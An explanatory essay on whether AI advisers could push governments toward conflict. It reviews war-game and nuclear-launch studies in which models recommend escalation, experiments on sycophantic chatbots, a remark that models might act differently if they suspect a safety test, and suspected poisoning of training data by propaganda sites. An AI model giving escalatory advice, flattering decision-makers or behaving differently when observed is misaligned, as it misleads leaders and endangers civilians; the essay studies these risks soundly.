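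The strong effect of public support is partly reassuring, because such an adviser would at least tell a government it had captured that an unpopular war was a bad idea. But the stories did not include the option of an agreement that neither side would fight, which citizens who supported the war out of fear might have preferred. And if the adviser's own forecasts had helped to frighten the public, it would be treating support that it had helped to create as a reason to give the same advice again.

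Chupilkin then gave four other models one of the stories, about an invasion to keep a neighbour in a great power's sphere of influence. Their average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most warlike model in this study, although it had been one of the two most restrained in the 2025 benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. It also became 19 points more willing to invade when the opportunity was about to disappear, while GPT-4o mini hardly changed. An adviser with that tendency would be especially risky in a race, where each side tends to believe that it will soon lose its chance.

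Even the language can affect a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country called Alpha in the last round of a board game. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its rival, Beta, had none. If Alpha launched, it always won the game, and Beta could not retaliate. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics.

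When Alpha was far ahead and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, its rate fell from 93 per cent in English to 17 per cent in Japanese. When Alpha would otherwise lose, language made little difference to Sonnet's rate, but a larger Claude model's rate fell from 90 per cent in English to 43 per cent in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was ahead. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, never launched in Japanese and launched in a minority of runs in every other language. The remaining five models launched in most runs in every language.

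To find the cause, Touchent told Sonnet which language to reason in, regardless of the prompt's language. The table shows the share of runs in which Sonnet recommended a launch when Alpha was already ahead.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| **English prompt** | 93% | 37% |
| **Japanese prompt** | 80% | 7% |

The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. Models reasoning in Japanese more often mentioned the moral consequences of a strike or the number of people it would kill. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims because of the country's history, but no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The top left figure is also more than double the 40 per cent launch rate that the same English question produced without any instruction about reasoning. That instruction was a single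 sentence that had nothing to do with war.

Two governments could therefore buy the same model, describe the same crisis to it in their own languages and receive different advice. It is hard to tell how large the effect would be in other situations, because the set-up is extreme and few real decisions involve a helpless enemy and guaranteed victory.

### Would people have done better?

Most of these studies don't compare models with human advisers, which is the comparison that matters most to a government deciding whether to use a model or its existing advisers. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) is the exception. The researchers recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, government, intelligence or academic security research, and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a crisis between US warships and Chinese militia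 boats near Taiwan. The game had two rounds and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. The researchers then had three OpenAI models simulate teams playing the same game.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as people did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. In the first round, all three models were more likely than people to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. However, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing than people to let an AI weapon select targets.

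Even after starting with de-escalation, the human teams chose aggressive actions in the second round 65 per cent of the time. GPT-4 did so 73 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 85 per cent and GPT-4o 86 per cent. There were so few human teams that the gap between them and GPT-4 could be due to chance. A war game gives people a crisis and a list of military options, and many of them use those options. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested people, and a human comparison might have made some of the models' results look less alarming, or more so.

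GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all made more aggressive choices when they had to write out a discussion among the team members first. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams but made GPT-4o more aggressive than people. The simulated discussions were poor imitations of real ones, because the participants made short statements and hardly ever disagreed. Whether the prompt described all the participants as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

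This last result matters for governments that might use a model to imitate a debate among advisers, because a leader who read the transcript could mistake one model's opinion for the agreement of six experts. In a human team, someone who distrusts the plan can slow it down. Lamparth and colleagues found little sign of that in their simulations, even when they told the models to include more disagreement.

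The study is also a limited measure of AI advice, because the models were told to imitate people rather than give their own recommendations, and most of the human players had an American perspective. Some older evidence suggests that machines escalate more than people. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on early American war games in which replacing human players with computer models made play more "rational" and led to more use of nuclear weapons. But those programs worked very differently from language models, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

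### How much a simulated crisis can prove

The strongest reason for caution is that the same model behaves very differently from one test to the next. GPT-5.2 appeared in three of the studies, and its results support conflicting conclusions about how it behaves.

| What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used or recommended nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Win a board game against a defenceless rival, in English | 100% of runs |
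| Lead a country in a crisis with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Lead a country in a crisis without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | under 2% of answers |

These rates are not directly comparable, since a game has many turns and each is a chance to escalate. But that alone probably does not explain such a wide range. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons more often the more a test rewarded winning and removed the consequences of a strike. Calling a model a hawk or a dove without describing the situation is therefore misleading.

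For the same reason, the extreme results do not predict that a model would recommend nuclear war to a real cabinet, but they are still useful as warnings about particular conditions. An official under pressure could easily describe a crisis the way Payne's briefings did, with a deadline, an untrustworthy enemy and disaster if the government backs down. The model might then recommend escalation. Officials can also write instructions that reduce escalation, which is the subject of *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025).

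Models may also recognise that a crisis is invented. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences, while Touchent presented the decision as a game because some models refused to discuss nuclear strikes when asked directly. A model might escalate if it thinks the scenario is fiction and nothing is at stake, or hold back to make a good impression if it thinks it is being tested for safety. Simulations could therefore overstate or understate how readily a model would escalate in a real crisis.

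The leading AI companies have since replaced the models in these studies with stronger ones, but more capable models have not reliably been more restrained. GPT-4 was much less violent than GPT-3.5 in Rivera and colleagues' simulations, but in the Taiwan game the later GPT-4o was the model that could be more aggressive than humans. Touchent tested nine recent models, and most of them launched a needless strike in more than half of the English runs. Newer models might be better at finding agreements that benefit both sides, or better at winning.

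The most informative test would give both countries something to gain from joint restraint, let them propose conditions and checks, and have human experts play the same game. It would also need a leader who could reject the models' advice. None of these experiments had such a leader, so they don't show whether people would have followed the advice.

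## Whether AI advice changes what people decide

A biased adviser can start a race only if leaders act on what it tells them. In the second table for North and South, North holds back if it puts the chance of South's restraint above two thirds. Suppose North's leader starts at 75 per cent and an AI adviser says 60. If the leader gives the two figures equal weight, the new estimate is 67.5 per cent and North still holds back. The decision changes only if the adviser's figure gets more than about 55 per cent of the weight. For a leader who started at 70 per cent, just over a third would be enough. So an adviser with modest influence could still change decisions, but mainly those of leaders who were already close to the threshold.

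People can trust a machine too much, accepting its recommendations without enough checking (*automation bias*), or too little, rejecting its advice even when it is good (*algorithm aversion*). Both have contributed to military disasters. In 2003, errors in the automated systems of Patriot missile batteries and a habit of leaving those systems on automatic led to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

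### Friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, respond to military advice from AI. Participants had to decide whether each plane belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as wing shape. In five initial practice rounds, they got 2.65 right on average, barely better than guessing.

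Participants then completed ten harder rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden plane. In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Whatever the description, the advice was wrong about half the time. Participants changed their answers after 23 per cent of recommendations.

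How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined quiz answers, familiarity and experience into a single index. They estimate that people with the lowest scores changed their answers 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. They suggest that people who know a little about a technology tend to overrate their understanding of it.

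These differences are small, and changing an answer is not always a mistake. Knowledge of AI also seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, about half of the changes made by those who knew least were corrections, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those who knew most.

### Do cadets do better?

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

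| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice of any kind | 23% | 14% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18% | 8% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45% | 44% |

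By either measure, wrong advice misled cadets less than half as often as civilians. Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But the number of rounds they report suggests that this row includes cases where the participant and the AI already agreed. Someone who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as averse to algorithms, so the true rate of aversion is probably much lower.

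The cadets' training, which includes courses on AI and on making decisions under pressure, may explain the gap, but Kahn and colleagues concede that they cannot prove it. The gap remained after they adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. It could also reflect West Point's selection of its students, or the timing of the civilians' test, which they took in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

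Cadets paid more attention than civilians to how reliable the adviser was supposed to be. They changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a better-tested adviser generally makes sense, but in this experiment the descriptions did not indicate which advice was better, because both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often. A government could make the same mistake if it trusted an AI system because of tests that had not covered the crisis it was facing.

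A cadet in the easier rounds could also check the advice by looking at the wings, but a minister can't check an estimate of a rival's intentions that way. The adviser's record might not help much either, since earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. After a year of correct advice on routine matters, a minister might therefore check the adviser's advice about a war less closely, even when it is wrong.

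What officials believe about AI may affect their judgement even when AI isn't advising them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Belief in AI as a 'Great Machine'* describes an experiment in which Christopher Whyte, a political scientist, put almost 700 American and European security and emergency professionals through simulated attacks. Most were more hesitant when AI alone was behind the attack than when human hackers were. But a small group, who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession and human expertise in general, took reckless risks. If leaders with similar beliefs thought a rival had handed its defence to AI, they might act rashly whatever their own advisers told them.

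### Advice that agrees with the leader

Keren Yarhi-Milo (2026), who studies how leaders make decisions in crises, warned in the TIME opinion article *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI could amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". A leader who already feared a rival would then come away more confident in that fear.

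In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether talking to an AI system changes people's decisions. About 1,500 Americans each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, whether to support an economic policy and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before making a final choice, they either had no conversation, chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary AI system, or chatted with a version told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

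The ordinary system was sycophantic. About 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it flattered users in all 30 tasks. Even so, it moved people away from their first leanings. Without AI, the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about one standard deviation apart. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's choices vary.) After a chat with the ordinary system, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82 per cent had expected the gap to widen.

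This probably happened because people had already thought of the reasons for their own view. If so, they learned more from the 38 per cent of considerations on the other side than from the 62 per cent on their own. The ordinary system also made people more accurate on questions with a right answer, so it wasn't just confusing them.

The more sycophantic version raised supporting considerations 77 per cent of the time and had no significant effect on the gap. It didn't make people more extreme than they would have been without AI, but it lacked the ordinary version's benefit. It also left them surer of their choices than the ordinary version did, while apparently correcting fewer of their errors. This partly supports Yarhi-Milo's concern about leaders becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

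Market pressure may not make sycophancy worse. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that 54 other AI models were on average about as sycophantic as the study's ordinary version, with no clear trend over time. However, a leader who promotes agreeable staff might prefer a more sycophantic AI.

Moving people away from their first leaning also doesn't necessarily make them more peaceful. The ordinary system moved the two groups by almost equal amounts in opposite directions. If it had the same effect on leaders in a crisis, it would make some hawks less hawkish and some doves more so. In the conflict game, a dove who becomes slightly more hawkish can frighten the other side, so the system could make peace more or less likely overall.

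Most participants had probably never thought about these problems, and the message that opened each chat described the problem fairly. Leaders, however, may have held their views for decades, and they can build those views into the question, as the KGB did when it asked its officers for signs of an attack it already expected. An AI system that accepted such a premise might never raise the arguments against it.

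Other research on whether AI changes settled views is mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a study of four divisive political issues in which standard chatbots did not change people's attitudes, though versions told to flatter or challenge users sometimes did. They also cite several experiments in which AI systems designed to persuade people succeeded. Someone who tampered with a government's AI adviser would presumably design it to persuade, so studies of ordinary chatbots could understate the danger.

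### Trusted but not followed

People can think highly of an adviser and still ignore its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. About a quarter of the 572 people in the study served as the human advisers.

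Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet those who talked to it gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the results are also compatible with AI advice having reduced donations by as much as £10. Maier and colleagues describe the evidence for no effect as weak to moderate. The study is still a good reason not to infer influence from surveys that ask people whether they trust AI.

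The advice may explain why so little changed. The AI endorsed the user's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47 per cent. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36.

This affects how well the simulated crises predict real advice. Because a model adapts to the person it is talking to, one that launches missiles when it runs a simulated country by itself might give milder advice to a cautious minister and harsher advice to an aggressive one. Tests in which a model answers a fixed prompt would miss both effects.

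Advice with a clearer direction can have more effect. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI system.

### When several AI systems agree

A government might try to protect itself by asking several AI systems the same question. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports an experiment on this approach, conducted in Japanese with 348 people. Participants read 50 short profiles and predicted one thing about each person, such as whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They then saw the predictions of one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time, and could change their answers.

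In two of the three tasks, people answered more accurately with three advisers than with one. In the income task, for example, accuracy rose from about 71 to 74 per cent. Having five advisers did not improve accuracy further. The results for panels of three show that agreement among the advisers mattered more than their number.

| | Switched to the panel's answer: all three agreed | Switched to the panel's answer: two against one | Kept a correct answer when the panel was wrong: all three agreed | Kept a correct answer when the panel was wrong: two against one |
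|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| **Reoffending** | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| **Dating** | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

In the income task, people who were right gave in to a unanimous but mistaken panel about four times in five. When one adviser dissented, they gave in two times in five. Some wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority, and others thought the majority was more likely to be correct. Although a little disagreement helped people keep their correct answers, advice from a panel of five that split three to two did not significantly improve accuracy in any task.

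Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the advisers agreed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The advisers probably agreed more often on straightforward cases, where it makes more sense to follow them. But all the advisers in a task were simple prediction programs trained on the same 500 cases, with a language model putting their reasons into words, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. A cabinet that consulted three language models trained on much the same text would face a similar problem.

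### Arms races in the laboratory

The experiments so far test advice on its own. In *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Birmingham, Khan (2017) tested what happens when two people also have to worry about each other, by having participants play simplified versions of Baliga and Sjöström's conflict games.

In the first experiment, pairs that could send each other non-binding messages before choosing made fewer of the choices that lead to an arms race. This happened even in a version where, in theory, players who cannot talk should always arm. The result supports Baliga and Sjöström's claim that talk can interrupt the chain of fear.

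Khan then tested whether a third party could provoke a conflict by recommending a choice. In some versions of the game, players were more aggressive with a recommendation than without one, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Players may have ignored the recommendation or thought the peaceful choice was safe. Others may have disliked unequal results or chosen what was best for both sides. The recommendation may also have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

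This is mildly reassuring about provocateurs, but less so about private advisers. Khan's players could see their own payoffs, so a recommendation gave them no new information about what was at stake for them. A leader who wants to know how much the country would lose by holding back alone has no list of payoffs to check and may get the figure from the adviser.

Khan also reviews experiments that suggest when restraint is easier. In one, players usually failed to reach the outcome that was best for everyone when they played once, but could reach it when they played repeatedly. In another, only one player knew the payoffs, and talk helped that player only when cooperating carried little risk. If the same is true of states, talk will help least in the rivalries Jervis worried about most, where a state that holds back alone suffers badly.

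### From the laboratory to a government

None of these experiments involved a head of government, months of advice from the same system or a decision that could start a war. Some used real money, but only in small amounts. It is hard to say whether these differences make the experiments overstate or understate how much AI advice would influence a government's decisions.

High stakes could make leaders more careful. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, people facing a panel of three switched to its answer 40 per cent of the time when predicting reoffending and 64 per cent when predicting income, perhaps because sending someone to prison felt more serious. But the time pressure and confusion of a crisis could have the opposite effect. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers more often in the harder rounds.

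Long use could also work either way. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leanings than other participants did, whereas we would expect the opposite if regular use reinforced people's existing opinions. But these regular users may have differed from occasional users in other ways. A ministry that relied on one system for years might also lose the staff who could have spotted its mistakes, which an hour-long experiment cannot reproduce.

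In nearly all of these tests of AI advice, people formed their own view before they heard from the AI, so they already had a position to defend. In a government, a minister may read the AI system's summary first, and it may shape the view they later bring to the discussion. The AI's influence could therefore be larger than the experiments suggest and harder to notice.

The experiments also gave people every option from the start. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system did not prompt them. If an AI adviser left out mutual restraint, as the British memorandum on the Seistan railway did, a minister could reject the adviser's recommendation without ever considering restraint.

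## How far governments already rely on AI

In Japan, officials use an AI system to draft ministers' answers in parliament, so the system can shape an answer before anyone in the ministry has decided what to say. Much of the publicly known government use of AI is similar or more routine. AI comes closest to life-and-death decisions in the American military, where software recommends targets and weapons. Albania has appointed an AI system as a minister, but so far the system has mostly helped people fill in forms.

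### Drafting and analysis

In autumn 2025 Britain's civil service asked staff for the first time whether AI saved them at least an hour a week, and 27 per cent said it did, as Dunton reports in *People Survey 2025* (2026). Almost 344,000 people in 102 organisations took part in the survey. The share was 57 per cent at the science and technology department but only 22 per cent at the tax authority and at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. It was 48 per cent at the Foreign Office, according to *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics. The Treasury and the trade and energy departments had similar figures, so AI seems to save the most time in departments that write policy and advise ministers.

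The survey recorded how much time people thought AI had saved them but not what they had used it for, so an official who planned a negotiation with it could give the same answer as one who tidied up emails. Time savings also vary by task. HeadTopics describes a trade department trial in which an AI tool called Redbox sped up some research tasks but slowed data analysis. The official release, *People survey results 2025* (2026), gives the survey's closing date as 21 October 2025, so the figures are more than a year old and use has probably grown since.

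AI's wording can also reach the top of government. A British newspaper photographed an aide to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on a train, using ChatGPT to make a speech more emotive. The chatbot recommended a passage about the working men's clubs and choirs that Britain lost as its heavy industry declined. The next day Burnham gave a speech attacking Margaret Thatcher's legacy of closed mines and factories. Labour politicians had made this criticism for decades, so ChatGPT may have changed only the wording.

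Japan's Digital Agency developed a system called Gennai, which officials use to research laws and draft answers for the Diet, Japan's parliament. A large pilot opened to about 100,000 officials on 29 May 2026 and aims to reach about 180,000, according to the agency's *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for “Government AI GENAI”* (2026). Reaching 180,000 would cover more than half of the country's roughly 290,000 general-service national civil servants, a total given by the news site Digital Today.

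SendTech Times' *Japan's Gennai AI Push Tests Public-Sector Guardrails For Diet Answers* reports that the government insists people remain responsible for Diet answers drafted with Gennai. The digital minister, Matsumoto, said that his staff draft his own answers with Gennai and check the facts before he reviews and approves them. How much this rule achieves depends on how much people change the drafts, and Matsumoto said it was difficult to quantify AI's share of the work. In a draft about a neighbour's navy, fact-checking would be less likely to catch a missing policy option than a wrong figure.

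### Recommending targets

The US military's main AI system for planning strikes is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It puts drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and other intelligence on a single map. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, software marks a possible target with a yellow box, and an operator selects it. The system then ranks the forces that could strike it, taking account of distance, fuel and time, and the operator can order the strike from the same screen.

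Anthropic's language model Claude lets users question the Maven system in ordinary language. A former technology chief of the programme said that language models can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions and develop possible courses of action. These uses matter more for the competitive trap than finding targets does, because a government's choice in the conflict game depends on what it thinks its rival will do.

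The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system existed. The total reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis (O'Connor, 2026). The first day's rate averaged one target every 86 seconds. That average does not measure how long anyone spent checking each target, because planners had probably prepared many of them in advance and several teams could work at once.

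A spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, said AI tools help people decide faster but "do not replace them or make targeting decisions" (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (GZERO Media, 2026) also reports that a human makes the final decision, but says the AI system recommends what to hit and with which weapon.

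Whether this amounts to delegation depends on how often officers reject or change those recommendations. Palantir and the Pentagon declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target. But CSIS says Maven can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous.

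Maven also reduces the number of people needed for targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using it matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With a team that small, far fewer people could notice a mistake or object to an order.

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. O'Connor cites reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released the findings of its investigation. GZERO Media cautions that people now blame AI even when there is no evidence that anyone used it.

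These uses of AI all concern how to fight a war, not whether to start one. In July the head of Central Command reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Feldstein argues that the systems find as many targets as possible but don't assess whether more strikes bring victory, and that leaders confused finding targets with winning.

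Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that the armed forces mainly use AI for maintenance, logistics and office work. But some military officials claim to have produced intelligence reports that "no human hands" have touched. If such reports reach leaders, AI could affect what they believe about a rival even when they never ask it for advice.

### Albania's AI minister

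Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI system a formal position. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a digital avatar named Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence with responsibility for public procurement, according to EUISS (2025), the European Union's foreign policy research institute. Rama hoped it would help fight corruption in government contracts.

In practice, Diella has been an assistant on the government's website, starting as a chatbot in January 2025. People tell it what they need, and it finds the right service and helps them prepare the document. In a November 2026 video message, the avatar claimed that it had handled more than 3 million interactions and helped issue over 160,000 documents, as 24 Ore reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The avatar described procurement as a new task.

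Accounts differ on what Diella, Albania's AI minister, does with government contracts. Jakes, in a January 2026 New York Times article reprinted as *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, cites a German research institute that credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. But Jakes also wrote that Diella would only "soon" be able to summarise bids and assess which bidder was best qualified. In August it had yet to start evaluating tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The government now plans to use AI to analyse risks and prepare paperwork in a new central purchasing system, as Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports.

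The people who run Diella may have more influence over contracts than the system does. Prosecutors allege that the director and deputy director of the agency that built it rigged tenders for a criminal group. The investigation continues, and those tenders do not include Diella's own development. Whoever controls such a system could instruct it to overlook certain evidence, and so use it to capture the government.

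An AI system's title is a poor guide to its influence. Diella has a seat in the cabinet but, as far as the public record shows, has made no important decisions. Maven's recommendations have helped determine which buildings American forces destroyed, though it has no formal authority.

### Why governments say they want it

Civilian governments mostly give domestic reasons for adopting AI. British ministers hope it will raise productivity in public services. Japan has a shrinking, ageing population, and its Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI Official Logo Released* calls government use of AI indispensable for maintaining services as workers become scarcer. The agency also wants the state to set an example for the rest of society. Rama wants Albania to join the European Union, which requires progress against corruption.

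The American military refers to rivals much more when it explains why it uses AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a new era of American dominance through an "AI-first" strategy. In March the head of Central Command said AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". That month the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a permanent programme so the country would keep its "decision advantage".

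These statements express a wish to stay ahead more than a fear of falling behind, but either would affect a rival in much the same way. Kulveit and colleagues describe a competitive handover driven by this kind of pressure. So far, the civilian cases offer little evidence of such a handover. A country that uses AI because it has too few clerks could still become dependent on it, but competition between states would not be the cause.

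### A few suppliers

Governments that use language models depend on a few companies. Palantir's software runs Maven, and Claude was supplying Maven's language features when the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over contract terms in 2026. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use of Claude, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using its products. According to Manson, American forces were still using Claude against Iran about a week later. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

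A Pentagon official, Emil Michael, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily start using other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply AI for classified networks. The dispute showed that a company can try to limit what a government does with its model, and that a government can try to punish the company for it. Anthropic stated its limits openly, so officials could dispute them or look for another supplier. They would find it much harder to respond to a slant in a model's advice that they had not noticed. Switching suppliers also leaves a government just as dependent on AI, because it does not bring back the staff whom AI replaced.

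The same companies serve several governments. Gennai used OpenAI's technology at its launch (OpenAI, 2025), and the British speechwriter used OpenAI's chatbot. Japan, Britain and the United States are allies, though, and a shared bias does the most harm between rivals, as in the conflict game. Great powers with their own AI companies will probably avoid relying on a rival's model, so the danger of a shared adviser may be greater between smaller rivals that have to buy from the same few firms.

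Foreign states can also try to influence a model's answers without hacking, by publishing text for it to learn from or find when it searches the web. The pro-Russian Pravda network of websites has published millions of articles that hardly anyone reads, and some researchers suspect they are meant for AI systems. Tests of how often chatbots repeat the network's claims have produced very different results. Gennai runs on a closed government network, which reduces the risk of leaks but cannot remove what a model has already learned in training. Even a publicly owned model would have this problem if it learned from the open web.

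### Was it the AI or the people?

Political leaders were talking about a race for AI before language models could have advised them. In 2017, years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, China's government published a plan to lead the field by 2030, and the Pentagon launched Project Maven.

Companies that sell AI to armed forces make the same argument. At a Palantir event, the company's chief executive, Alex Karp, described "a have, have-not world" and said it was important for the West to have capabilities that others lacked, according to Newsmax. Palantir stands to gain if governments agree. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system.

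An AI adviser that recommended racing could be repeating what people had said for years, and the government might have raced without it. A model's advice can match a leader's decision because the advice changed the decision, because the leader had asked for that advice, or because both reflect the same speeches and newspapers.

The Iran war shows how hard these explanations are to separate. The Ukrainian article *Війна з Іраном могла початися через "психоз" ШІ* (ITnews) discusses the hypothesis that AI models flattered American planners with forecasts of a quick victory. Marcus also finds it easy to imagine that senior officials fell for a sycophantic system (*In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*). Neither has direct evidence. Both rely on the facts that the military used AI, that language models tend to flatter, and that the war went worse than its planners expected.

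Some evidence points the other way. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, warned Trump that toppling the Iranian regime was not possible, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Kirkwood (2026) in *WSJ: Trump Ignored Gabbard's Advice*. If the report is right, Trump had an accurate warning from a person and went ahead anyway.

A language model might have given a similar warning. The World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* tested this by asking Claude for a memo to the president based only on information from before the war. Claude put the chance of a rapid Iranian collapse at 10 to 15 per cent and predicted that Iran would quickly close the Strait of Hormuz. The test was done after the fact, so Claude may have known how the war had gone despite the instruction. The prompt also asked specifically about risks, which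 an official hoping for good news might not have done.

AI could also have made war more likely without advising leaders. Leaders who believed that software could find and strike thousands of targets in a month might have expected to lose less in a war or gain more from it, and either expectation makes a government more hawkish in the conflict game. They would still have made the decision themselves, but AI's abilities would have affected it. Nobody has shown that this happened either, and governments started wars in the hope of a quick victory before AI existed.

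To show that AI advice had moved a government towards rivalry, investigators would need to know what the leader intended beforehand. Suppose the minutes of a Monday meeting record that a president plans to accept a mutual limit on some weapon. On Tuesday an AI system estimates a 60 per cent chance that the rival will keep to the limit, where human analysts had estimated 75 per cent. On Wednesday the president rejects the limit and cites the lower figure. Investigators would also need the exact question, in case an official had worded it to get a pessimistic answer, and they would need to ask the same model many times to see whether the answer was a fluke. Even then, the president might have used the forecast as an excuse for a decision made for other reasons.

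A change of supplier could provide stronger evidence. When the Pentagon replaces Claude with another model, officials could give both models the same intelligence for a few weeks and compare their recommendations. If the new model were consistently more hawkish, and decisions became more hawkish at the same time with no change in the rival's behaviour, the model would be a plausible cause. Japan's gradual rollout would similarly let researchers compare officials who already have Gennai with those still waiting for it, though most of these officials' work has little to do with war.

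No public record documents a case in which AI advice moved a government into an arms race or a similar contest. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because the prompts, answers and minutes that would reveal it are mostly secret. The American report on the Soviet war scare of 1983 became public in 2015, and with the same delay a comparable report about 2026 would appear in 2058.

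## Whether citizens want the race

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and in several other Western countries more people would pause its development than continue it. Most Americans also want their country to develop AI faster than China does. These views can be consistent if people want every country to slow down but don't want their own to slow down alone. A public that felt this way would be in a competitive trap. The polls also fit other explanations, partly because pollsters rarely ask about all countries slowing down together.

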